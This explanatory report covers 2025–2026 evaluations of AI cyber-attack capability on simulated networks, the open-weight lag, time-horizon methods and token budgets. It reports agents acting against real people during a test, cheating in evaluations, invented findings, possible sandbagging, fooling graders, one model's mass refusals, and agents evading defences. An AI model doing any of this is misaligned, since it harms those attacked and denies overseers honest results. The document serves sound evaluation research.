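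A capture-the-flag task ends when the agent finds the flag. In a real attack, an intruder who gets into one machine often still has to explore the network, find passwords and move to more valuable machines.

Agents were still poor at autonomous cyber attacks in 2025. For its December 2025 trends report, the AI Security Institute used a cyber range with nine flags and published results for the first three. It tested each flag separately, so agents could attempt the second without completing the first. Models were getting better at finding the easiest flag but rarely found the other two.

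In 2026 the institute published results from two new ranges. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring its surroundings to taking over the whole network. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

"Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and valves. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack. The agent must get through office systems to reach the industrial ones. Cooling Tower has far fewer steps than The Last Ones, but models took longer to solve it, so the number of steps is a poor guide to how hard a range is.

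Before Mythos Preview, no model had completed either range. In March 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises British organisations on cyber security, described progress on a simulated attack on a company. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the NCSC reported that the best public models had gone from almost no progress to completing more than half the attack within 18 months. A full attempt cost about £65. Models did much worse at stages that needed reverse engineering or the management of several processes at once.

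### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, finishing it in three of ten attempts. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Mythos Preview's results varied widely between attempts. Its three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18 of the 32 steps.

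Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the office systems, so its failure does not show how well it could attack industrial equipment.

Anthropic had estimated that other companies would need another six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), but OpenAI released one in less than a month. By the end of April, the institute had reported that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts and outperformed Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tasks.

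In May the AI Security Institute reported that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 had now finished The Last Ones in three of ten.

Ten attempts are too few to measure these rates precisely. The 95% Wilson interval is 11% to 60% for three successes in ten, and 31% to 83% for six. The difference between GPT-5.5's two results could easily be due to chance, and chance might also explain part of Mythos Preview's improvement on The Last Ones. The Cooling Tower result is clearer evidence of progress, because no model had finished that range before.

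A small improvement in how reliably an agent completes each step can greatly increase how often it finishes a long range. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, an agent that succeeded at each step 96.3% of the time would finish about 30% of its attempts, and one that succeeded 98.4% of the time would finish about 60%. Real steps differ in difficulty, and an agent can often retry one, but the same effect helps explain how models went from never finishing the range to finishing it regularly within a few months.

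### How far behind open-weight models are

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are closed models, so their developers can monitor users, block dangerous requests and withdraw access. Nobody can do this for an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and users can often undo its training to refuse harmful requests. Defenders can therefore use the time before open-weight models catch up to prepare.

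In July 2026 the institute published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, it found the closed model with the most similar scores and counted the months between their release dates. The strongest open-weight model it tested was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on capture-the-flag tasks, and Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier, on the cyber ranges.

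AISI concluded that open-weight models were four to seven months behind. Its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had put the gap at six to ten months.

The headline estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, the study's other open-weight model, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. V4-Pro was about five months behind on capture-the-flag tasks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leading closed models even when it came out. The institute treats the cyber range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than capture-the-flag tasks. It also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a particular security skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

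The open-weight models were cheaper to run. At advertised prices, using 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but the extra attempts would help only with steps that V4-Pro sometimes completes.

These estimates may slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because the institute did not tune its agents for them. The gap is also a poor guide to the future, since GLM-5.2 had matched models from before the jump in April, and the institute said it could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat that jump.

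### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, with plans to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested the model together and published their first results on 23 July. They could run only a small selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code they choose on the target. The best closed models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

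The testers also ran Kimi K3 on The Last Ones. The table lists its results with others the institute has published for this range.

| Model | Average steps, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (newer checkpoint) | Not given | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (May 2026) | Not given | 3 of 10 |
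| GLM-5.2 | 11 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Best American models (mid-2026) | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models but ahead of GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 of Opus 4.6, which came out about five months earlier. This fits the institute's estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap.

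Kimi K3 completed one attack in full. That can matter more than its average result when an attacker has many possible targets, because even a low success rate could then produce some successful attacks. The institutes concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it access and told it to. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

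Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, point out that the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison was not with those models as customers use them. An attacker can download an open-weight model and run it unmonitored, but would have to get past the safeguards on a closed one. The practical gap for attackers may therefore be smaller than the gap in scores. Woodward and Rogoyski also note that Kimi K3's overall cyber rating came from ExploitBench alone and is therefore uncertain.

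### Zero Energy

By the summer of 2026 the best models were finishing The Last Ones in most attempts, so AISI needed harder ranges. It had also paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents acted against real people and organisations during a test. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its testing around the start of October.

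On 1 December the institute published results from its hardest range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Experts spent five months building the range, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*.

Zero Energy differs from The Last Ones mainly in that it has stronger security controls and its designers did not deliberately plant a route for the attacker. An agent that keeps looking will eventually be able to find the planted route on The Last Ones, but on Zero Energy it has to find weaknesses the designers missed.

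OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 attempts it completed, and a fault in the institute's equipment stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, which shows that the range was not simply easy.

Twelve successes in 12 attempts give a 95% Wilson interval of 76% to 100% for the success rate, and even 76% is high for an attack. The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

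The AI Security Institute had expected the range to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). The institute called the results a rapid advance since April and said it expected to test models from other companies.

The conditions still favoured the agents. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up mistake gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The head start makes the fastest time a less reliable guide to how quickly the model could attack a similar network without it.

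In April the institute had said it planned ranges with active monitoring, software that detects attacks on individual machines, and people or systems that respond in real time. Zero Energy shows that agents can get past stronger protections, but it doesn't show whether they could avoid detection, because no security team was watching.

### What the ranges leave out

In its first published results on Mythos Preview, AISI said the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them. AISI said it could not be sure the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

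Its caution was reasonable, because the early ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a careless agent could score as well as a careful one. Suppose an agent could complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones without fail, but each step had a 5% chance of alerting a defender who would immediately shut it out. The agent would finish only about 19% of its attempts (0.95^32). With a 1% chance per step, it would finish about 72%.

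Woodward and Rogoyski report that in March 2026 the NCSC described AI models' attacks as noisy and fairly easy to detect. Mythos Preview and the GPT-6 models came out later, so newer agents may behave differently.

In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in China built eight simulated company networks with 156 machines to test agents. Some were defended by antivirus software or honeypots, which are decoys that reveal an intruder who touches them. The researchers also used 15 real web applications to test whether agents could get in from outside. The applications had 110 known or newly planted flaws between them, including some that had not been public.

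GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did best of the six systems, solving 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks and 16.1% of the web tasks. With more detailed hints, it solved 46.3% and 33.0%. Agents sometimes changed their attacks to get past defences on a machine, but they also triggered honeypots and left warning signs. Liu and colleagues concluded that existing systems could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish.

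AISI's two earlier ranges started after the agent had gained access, so they didn't test whether it could break in. The 16.1% result suggests that breaking in could be a serious obstacle, though less of one than the figure implies, because a single flaw in a website may be enough for an attacker.

The consulting firm Booz Allen also tested models against a defended company network. It gave each model an attacking machine but no ready-made tools, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. The firm checked how far each model got using network records, security logs and intrusion sensors, instead of relying on the models' own reports. Only Claude Mythos reached the end. This is evidence that at least one model could get through some defences, although sensors that record an intruder are a weaker defence than staff who respond.

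The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Nobody had planted a flaw or planned a route to a solution in these challenges.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
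| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws. One was in a widely used database system and could let an attacker who could reach a vulnerable server run commands on it. Another was in a common browser, but Irregular had turned off one of the browser's protections for the test, so an attacker would have needed a second flaw to take over a normal copy.

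The model that broke into Zero Energy in every completed run failed most of Irregular's challenges. Zero Energy's network was built in five months and may contain more mistakes than a product that many people have spent years attacking and repairing. Many real companies, however, have older and less well-maintained networks than Zero Energy's.

Irregular also tested evasion separately, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52% of attempts, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Astra scored 100% on the firm's simulated network attacks and on its set of smaller tasks about finding and exploiting flaws. If the evasion tasks are a fair guide, newer models have become much better at breaking in without becoming better at staying hidden, which would make active defenders more important. Evasion is also the ability that AISI's published range scores measure least.

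OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a stronger claim about the same model. It rates the model's cyber abilities as "Critical", making it the first to reach that level under the company's rules. The rating means that, with suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Both findings can be true, since a model may break into many well-protected systems and still fail against the best-protected ones, but how capable it appears depends on what counts as "well-protected".

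Over two weeks, AISI staff used several models to look for mistakes in a test copy of the institute's research platform. AISI says they found and fixed several real problems, one of which would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The exercise shows that models can find weaknesses in a system that specialists have built and defended, but it did not test autonomy, because the institute's own engineers and security staff ran the search.

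In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work but succeeded in only a small number of intrusions. It also exaggerated and invented findings, so the attackers had to check its work. AISI's tests have a related problem, since the institute has found agents cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

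In November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were using agent software designed for security testing, often with cheap open-weight models. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. For now, reported attacks look more like The Last Ones than Zero Energy, and the immediate danger is to networks with known weaknesses that their owners haven't fixed.

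## Task length and computing budget, 2026

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in expert working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. AISI uses it to measure task length, which a success rate alone does not show. In 2026 the institute twice found that the horizon was growing faster than it had estimated. It then found that the estimate depended heavily on how many tokens it let the models use.

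### From success rates to a time horizon

Testers first measure how long people take to complete each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. The testers then run each model on the same tasks several times and record how often it succeeds.

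Next they fit a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give METR's original formula:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes, and the logarithm on the left is natural. The fit finds the values of α and β that best match the results. A larger β means success falls faster as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length has the same effect in the formula, whether from five minutes to ten or from five hours to ten.

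Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of each of five lengths:

| Expert time | Successes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95 |
| 16 minutes | 86 |
| 64 minutes | 65 |
| 256 minutes (about 4 hours) | 35 |
| 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours) | 14 |

The best fit has an α of about 4.2 and a β of about 0.6. At the 50% horizon, *p* is 0.5 and the left side is zero, so log₂(*t*) is 4.2 / 0.6, or 7, and *t* is 128 minutes. At the 80% horizon, the left side is log(4), or 1.39, so log₂(*t*) is about 4.7 and *t* is about 26 minutes. None of the tasks took 26 minutes, so that figure comes from the fitted curve between the measured points.

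METR estimated a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% horizon of two hours doesn't mean the model has an even chance on every two-hour task.

For the same reason, the curve doesn't show when an agent is likely to go wrong during a task. Some analysts have read it as a steady risk of failure per minute, like radioactive decay. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that results from many different tasks can't separate a risk that changes during a task from differences between tasks. Separating them requires repeated runs of the same task.

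METR's human times also come from people who are new to the task. A two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelance contractor could finish in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

### How fast the horizon grows

Once testers have horizons for models released at different dates, they can fit an exponential trend:

horizon after *m* months = starting horizon × 2^(*m*/*d*)

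The doubling time, *d*, is the number of months the horizon takes to double. If the doubling time is eight months, the horizon grows 2.8-fold in one year and eightfold in two years. If it is 4.7 months, the horizon grows 5.9-fold in one year and about 34-fold in two years.

In November 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% success rates. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at 80% success, counting from late 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. In May, AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend.

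No single model accounts for the 4.7-month doubling time. When the institute left out one model at a time, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times a year. But the fit used few models, and the November fit used even fewer, so some of the change between the two estimates may be noise. Leaving out models also can't reveal an error that affects all of them, such as wrong figures for how long experts take on the longest tasks.

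The suite's six tasks of eight hours or more are the weakest part of the estimate, because the institute has few human timings for them. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens. With the same limit, GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and it solved the sixth every time once the institute removed the limit.

Because of these near-perfect scores, the institute's error bars for the two models extend very far upwards. Six tasks are also a small sample, and a different six might have been much harder for AI.

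### METR's estimates

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), estimated OpenAI's o3 to have a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. It found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. The AI Security Institute later used METR's results to calculate the doubling time of the 80% horizon for models from late 2024 onwards, and got 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with it. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

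| Estimate | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | Software | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| AISI using METR's results, May 2026 | Software | 4.0 to 4.2 months | 7 to 8 times |
| METR, November 2026 | Mostly software | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The cyber and software estimates for recent models are close, which makes it less likely that the fast growth is a quirk of one set of tasks. But the estimates are not fully independent, because METR's tasks include some cyber security and the two organisations tested many of the same models.

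METR also ran out of long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human completion times for the longest tasks were more often guesses. In May 2026 METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with its existing tasks. Its November update, which gave the 27-hour horizon, added much longer tasks. Growth from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 would mean a doubling every 4.2 months, but the two figures come from different tasks, so they can't be used to check the 3.6-month doubling time.

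The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

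If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thought, every model's time horizon doubles but the growth rate stays the same. An error that affects only the short tasks or only the long ones would change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would cause such an error.

Nguyen and Fithian found another problem with the scale when they reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of two minutes, so progress from three minutes to 30 was much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend can look fast simply because models are in the range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult. The analysis covers only METR's tasks, but some of AISI's cyber horizons fall in that range, including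 the 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Larger budgets for cyber tasks

AISI's time horizons in May all came from attempts limited to 2.5 million tokens. By then, the institute had evidence that this limit was too low for the newest models. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes tests with the security company Irregular on test-time compute, the computing a model uses while it works on a task.

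Testers had usually kept budgets small because larger ones made little difference. Older models lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from a mistake, so extra spending only prolonged the same failure. AISI and Irregular each reran part of their private cyber tests with much larger budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. To keep such long attempts going, AISI used compaction, which condenses the agent's earlier history so that more of it fits within the limited text a model can consider at once.

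Models released in November 2025 made good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, and gained more from them than older models did. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have counted those tasks as failures.

Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, gaining another 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens, a further 25-fold increase. At the 50-million-token limit, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, but a test requires many tasks and several attempts at each.

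Irregular proposed choosing the budget per attempt that gives the lowest cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose 100 attempts produce two successes with a budget of $1 per attempt, 25 with $5, and 40 with $20. Each success then costs $50, $20 and $50 respectively. The cost per success is lowest at $5 because, with a larger budget, much of the extra money goes on attempts that have already gone wrong. This method helps estimate what an attack would cost, but a tester who stopped at $5 per attempt would miss the 15 extra successes that the $20 budget produces.

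### Seven benchmarks

The March results covered only cyber tasks. In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues reported on larger budgets in other subjects. They ran six models on five benchmarks and reused AISI's earlier results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and for five models on The Last Ones. The combined results covered 12 models and seven benchmarks, but only Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were tested on all seven.

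The models had between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt on the five main benchmarks. When the running record passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary. An agent could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, but the attempt ended if another AI model judged that three answers in a row were effectively the same. Half of the attempts included feedback on the answers.

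The table shows three gains in percentage points, averaged across the models. The first is the gain from using the tested budget rather than the top of the range that other testers normally use. The second is the gain from the first submission to the best of repeated submissions. The third is the gain from splitting the same total budget between ten separate attempts, only one of which has to succeed.

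| Benchmark | Usual budget → tested budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Repeated submissions | Ten shorter attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software projects) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
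| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

The larger budget helped most in mathematics and on the expert questions, although the gains varied by about ten points either way. The FrontierMath figure is also based on only 12 tasks, so each task is worth more than eight points.

Extra tokens barely raised scores on HealthBench, where all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000. An agent can't easily check its own medical advice the way it can test a program by running it. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a different scaffold or grading method might still have shown a gain. The large HealthBench gains in the last two columns come from a different scoring method, which counts an answer as a success if it scores above a fixed threshold.

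AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research from the summer of 2026, reports a larger rise on the two software benchmarks than the table does, about 25%, because it starts from one million tokens. The table starts from 7.3 million and 16 million, by which point the models had already made most of the gain. Both results are consistent with a curve that rises steeply and then flattens.

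On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached 50 million tokens, so those scores are minimums. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest, Sonnet 4.5, had probably reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview levelled off because it was already completing most of the steps.

Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. Repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the agent learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it didn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. The researchers found no significant effect of feedback on the other three benchmarks.

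These gains are larger than many users would see. An agent that received no feedback still got credit if any of its answers was right, even though it couldn't tell which one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. A patient can't test ten pieces of medical advice the way a programmer can run ten versions of a program and keep the one that works.

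Whether an agent does better with one long attempt or several short ones depends on the task. Ten short attempts work well for questions that need little preparation, but software and mathematics tasks need a long run before starting over helps. Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath when the researchers split their budget across several attempts. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that on a shape-packing puzzle, three sessions beat both one long session and ten short ones with the same 100 million tokens. It also found that after the first few compactions, agents gained no more from continuing than they would have from independent fresh attempts.

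Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks where the researchers compared model generations. They were more reliable on five, but used fewer tokens on only four. They also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### Tokens and task length

Long tasks generally need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts them off first. To measure this, AISI took 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, and found the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each one. It reports that the tokens a task needs and the time it takes a human follow a power law, in which one quantity grows in proportion to the other raised to a fixed exponent, here roughly 0.7 to 1.0. It says a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions.

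The examples don't fit if the exponent applies to human time. Even with an exponent of 1.0, an hour-long task would take only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. An increase from thousands of tokens to millions, about a thousandfold, would require an exponent of about 1.7.

They fit better if the exponent applies to the tokens:

human time ∝ tokens^0.7, or equivalently tokens ∝ human time^1.43

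An hour-long task would then need about 350 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. If the one-minute task took 5,000 tokens, an hour-long task would take about 1.7 million and a task lasting a full 168-hour week about 2.6 billion. A 40-hour working week would take only about 340 million, so the exponent would have to be below 0.7 to match the last example. With an exponent of 1.0, the examples don't fit, whichever variable it applies to. They therefore fit only if the exponent applies to tokens and is at or below the bottom of the stated range.

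This affects how many tokens to budget for a test. If the exponent applies to human time, a task twice as long needs at most twice the tokens, but if it applies to tokens and is 0.7, the longer task needs 2.7 times as many.

AISI's other results suggest that the example budgets are too high for some cyber tasks. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest capture-the-flag tasks with at most 2.5 million tokens each, or about 300,000 per hour of expert time. But no model finished The Last Ones, which takes an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens (1.5 million per expert hour). AISI acknowledges that individual tasks vary a lot around the trend and that newer models may need fewer tokens.

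### The horizon at 50 million tokens

AISI recalculated its cyber horizons for different token budgets. One recent model's 80% horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. For the best models, the same increase raised the horizon from roughly two hours to 14.

The 14-hour estimate is weak because it is longer than any task in the suite. In May the institute had said that without the 2.5 million token limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. For the later analysis it used a penalised fit, which discourages extreme values for the curve when the data don't settle them, so the estimate depends partly on the strength of the penalty. It is safer to conclude that with 50 million tokens, the tasks were too easy to measure the best models' horizons reliably.

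A larger budget also raises the measured growth rate, because newer models gain more from it. Suppose the larger budget raises an older model's horizon from ten minutes to 15, and a newer model's from 40 minutes to four hours. The newer model's horizon is then four times as long as the older one's with the small budget, which is two doublings, and 16 times as long with the large budget, which is four. Since the time between the two releases is the same, the doubling time is half as long with the large budget.

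AISI found that for models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Dividing the earlier estimate of 4.7 months by 1.6 to get 2.9 months would be unreliable, because the 4.7 months covers models from late 2024 to February 2026, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, while the 60% compares two budgets over a later and shorter period.

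According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, the horizon in that later period doubled every 67 to 91 days with the small budget and every 40 to 50 days with the large one. Even the small-budget trend was much faster than a doubling every 4.7 months, or about 143 days. Comparing the two ranges at their low ends and at their high ends gives a difference of 70% to 80%, slightly more than AISI's 60%, so all these figures are approximate.

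If the horizon kept doubling every 40 to 50 days for a year, it would grow by a factor of about 160 to 560. The trend is poor evidence that this will happen, because it is based on a few models over a short period, and some of them scored near the top of the test. The trend does show that a doubling time means little unless the tester also reports the computing budget.

AISI now tests the best models with several token budgets and is looking for a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more tokens no longer let a model solve harder tasks. It is also trying to predict the results of runs with large budgets from runs with smaller ones. As of late November 2026, AISI had listed no newer doubling time on its blog, so its published estimates do not include the GPT-6 models that broke into its hardest cyber range.

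## Cheating, task avoidance and other threats to the scores, 2025 to 2026

An agent can look weaker than it is if its token budget is too small or the sandbox is broken. It may also refuse a task, give up on one it could have solved, or recognise the test and deliberately do badly. Other problems inflate its score, for example when it reaches the answer by a route the testers didn't intend, or convinces a grader that it has finished work it hasn't done.

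A success rate does not show any of this. Two agents can both score 40% even if one tried every task and the other refused half of them.

### Broken tasks and lenient judges

In July 2025 the institute published lessons from an exercise in which an international network of testing bodies ran the same agent tests. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They were more interested in learning how to test agents than in how well the models did.

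The UK led the work on cyber security. The testers ran two openly released models, which they called E and F, on two public sets of capture-the-flag tasks. They then changed one setting at a time, such as the token limit, the instructions or the tools.

Faults in the test environment turned up in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. In one task, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of the mistake. In another, the agent needed a file from the internet that it couldn't reach from the sandbox, and both models failed all ten attempts. The testers found most of these faults by searching the transcripts for phrases such as "Timeout", so the percentages measure how often a fault occurred, not how often it caused the failure. They thought more capable models would probably have found a way around many of the faults,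 in which case a broken environment can exaggerate the difference between a weak model and a strong one.

The models also failed in different ways. Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed runs and Model E in less than 10%, but Model E was more likely to get stuck. In 29% of its attempts, it made exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row. Doubling the token limit to five million therefore produced almost no extra successes. AISI warned that more capable models might benefit more from a higher limit, and its 2026 tests with larger budgets showed that they did.

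Singapore led the other half of the exercise, which tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. This half used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Two AI models judged the agents' behaviour, and people checked the judgements. One model's judgements differed from people's about 23% of the time, and the other's about 28%. In most languages the models were more lenient than people, because they missed inconsistencies and finer points.

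Agents could also appear safe because they lacked ability. In Farsi, agents often started a harmful task but failed to finish it because they used the tools badly. The testers expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable. They concluded that testers should examine how an agent worked as well as whether it passed.

### What 6,390 transcripts contained

In October 2025 the institute published a similar check of its own cyber tests. It had run nine models from two unnamed developers on 71 private capture-the-flag tasks, with ten attempts at each. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once, two to four times as many as models from early 2024.

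The researchers first read a sample of failed attempts. They then measured the length of every transcript and counted how often each agent used its tools. Finally, they searched for particular phrases and had another AI model look for statements such as claims that the task was impossible. Checking 90 failed transcripts for one such statement cost about £30. At that rate, checking all 6,390 would have cost about £2,100 per statement. The institute has since helped build Inspect Scout and Transect to make this kind of analysis easier.

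The most serious problem was with a model the researchers called B4. About 30% of its transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and almost all of the model's messages in them were refusals. It usually typed these refusals into the tool for submitting flags, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

The effect on B4's score depends on which attempts it refused. If it refused a random 30% of its attempts, it would still make about seven real attempts at each task, so its chance of solving the task at least once would fall only somewhat. But if it always refused the same 30% of tasks, it could solve at most 70% of the full set. The researchers said they couldn't judge whether B4 could solve the tasks it hadn't tried.

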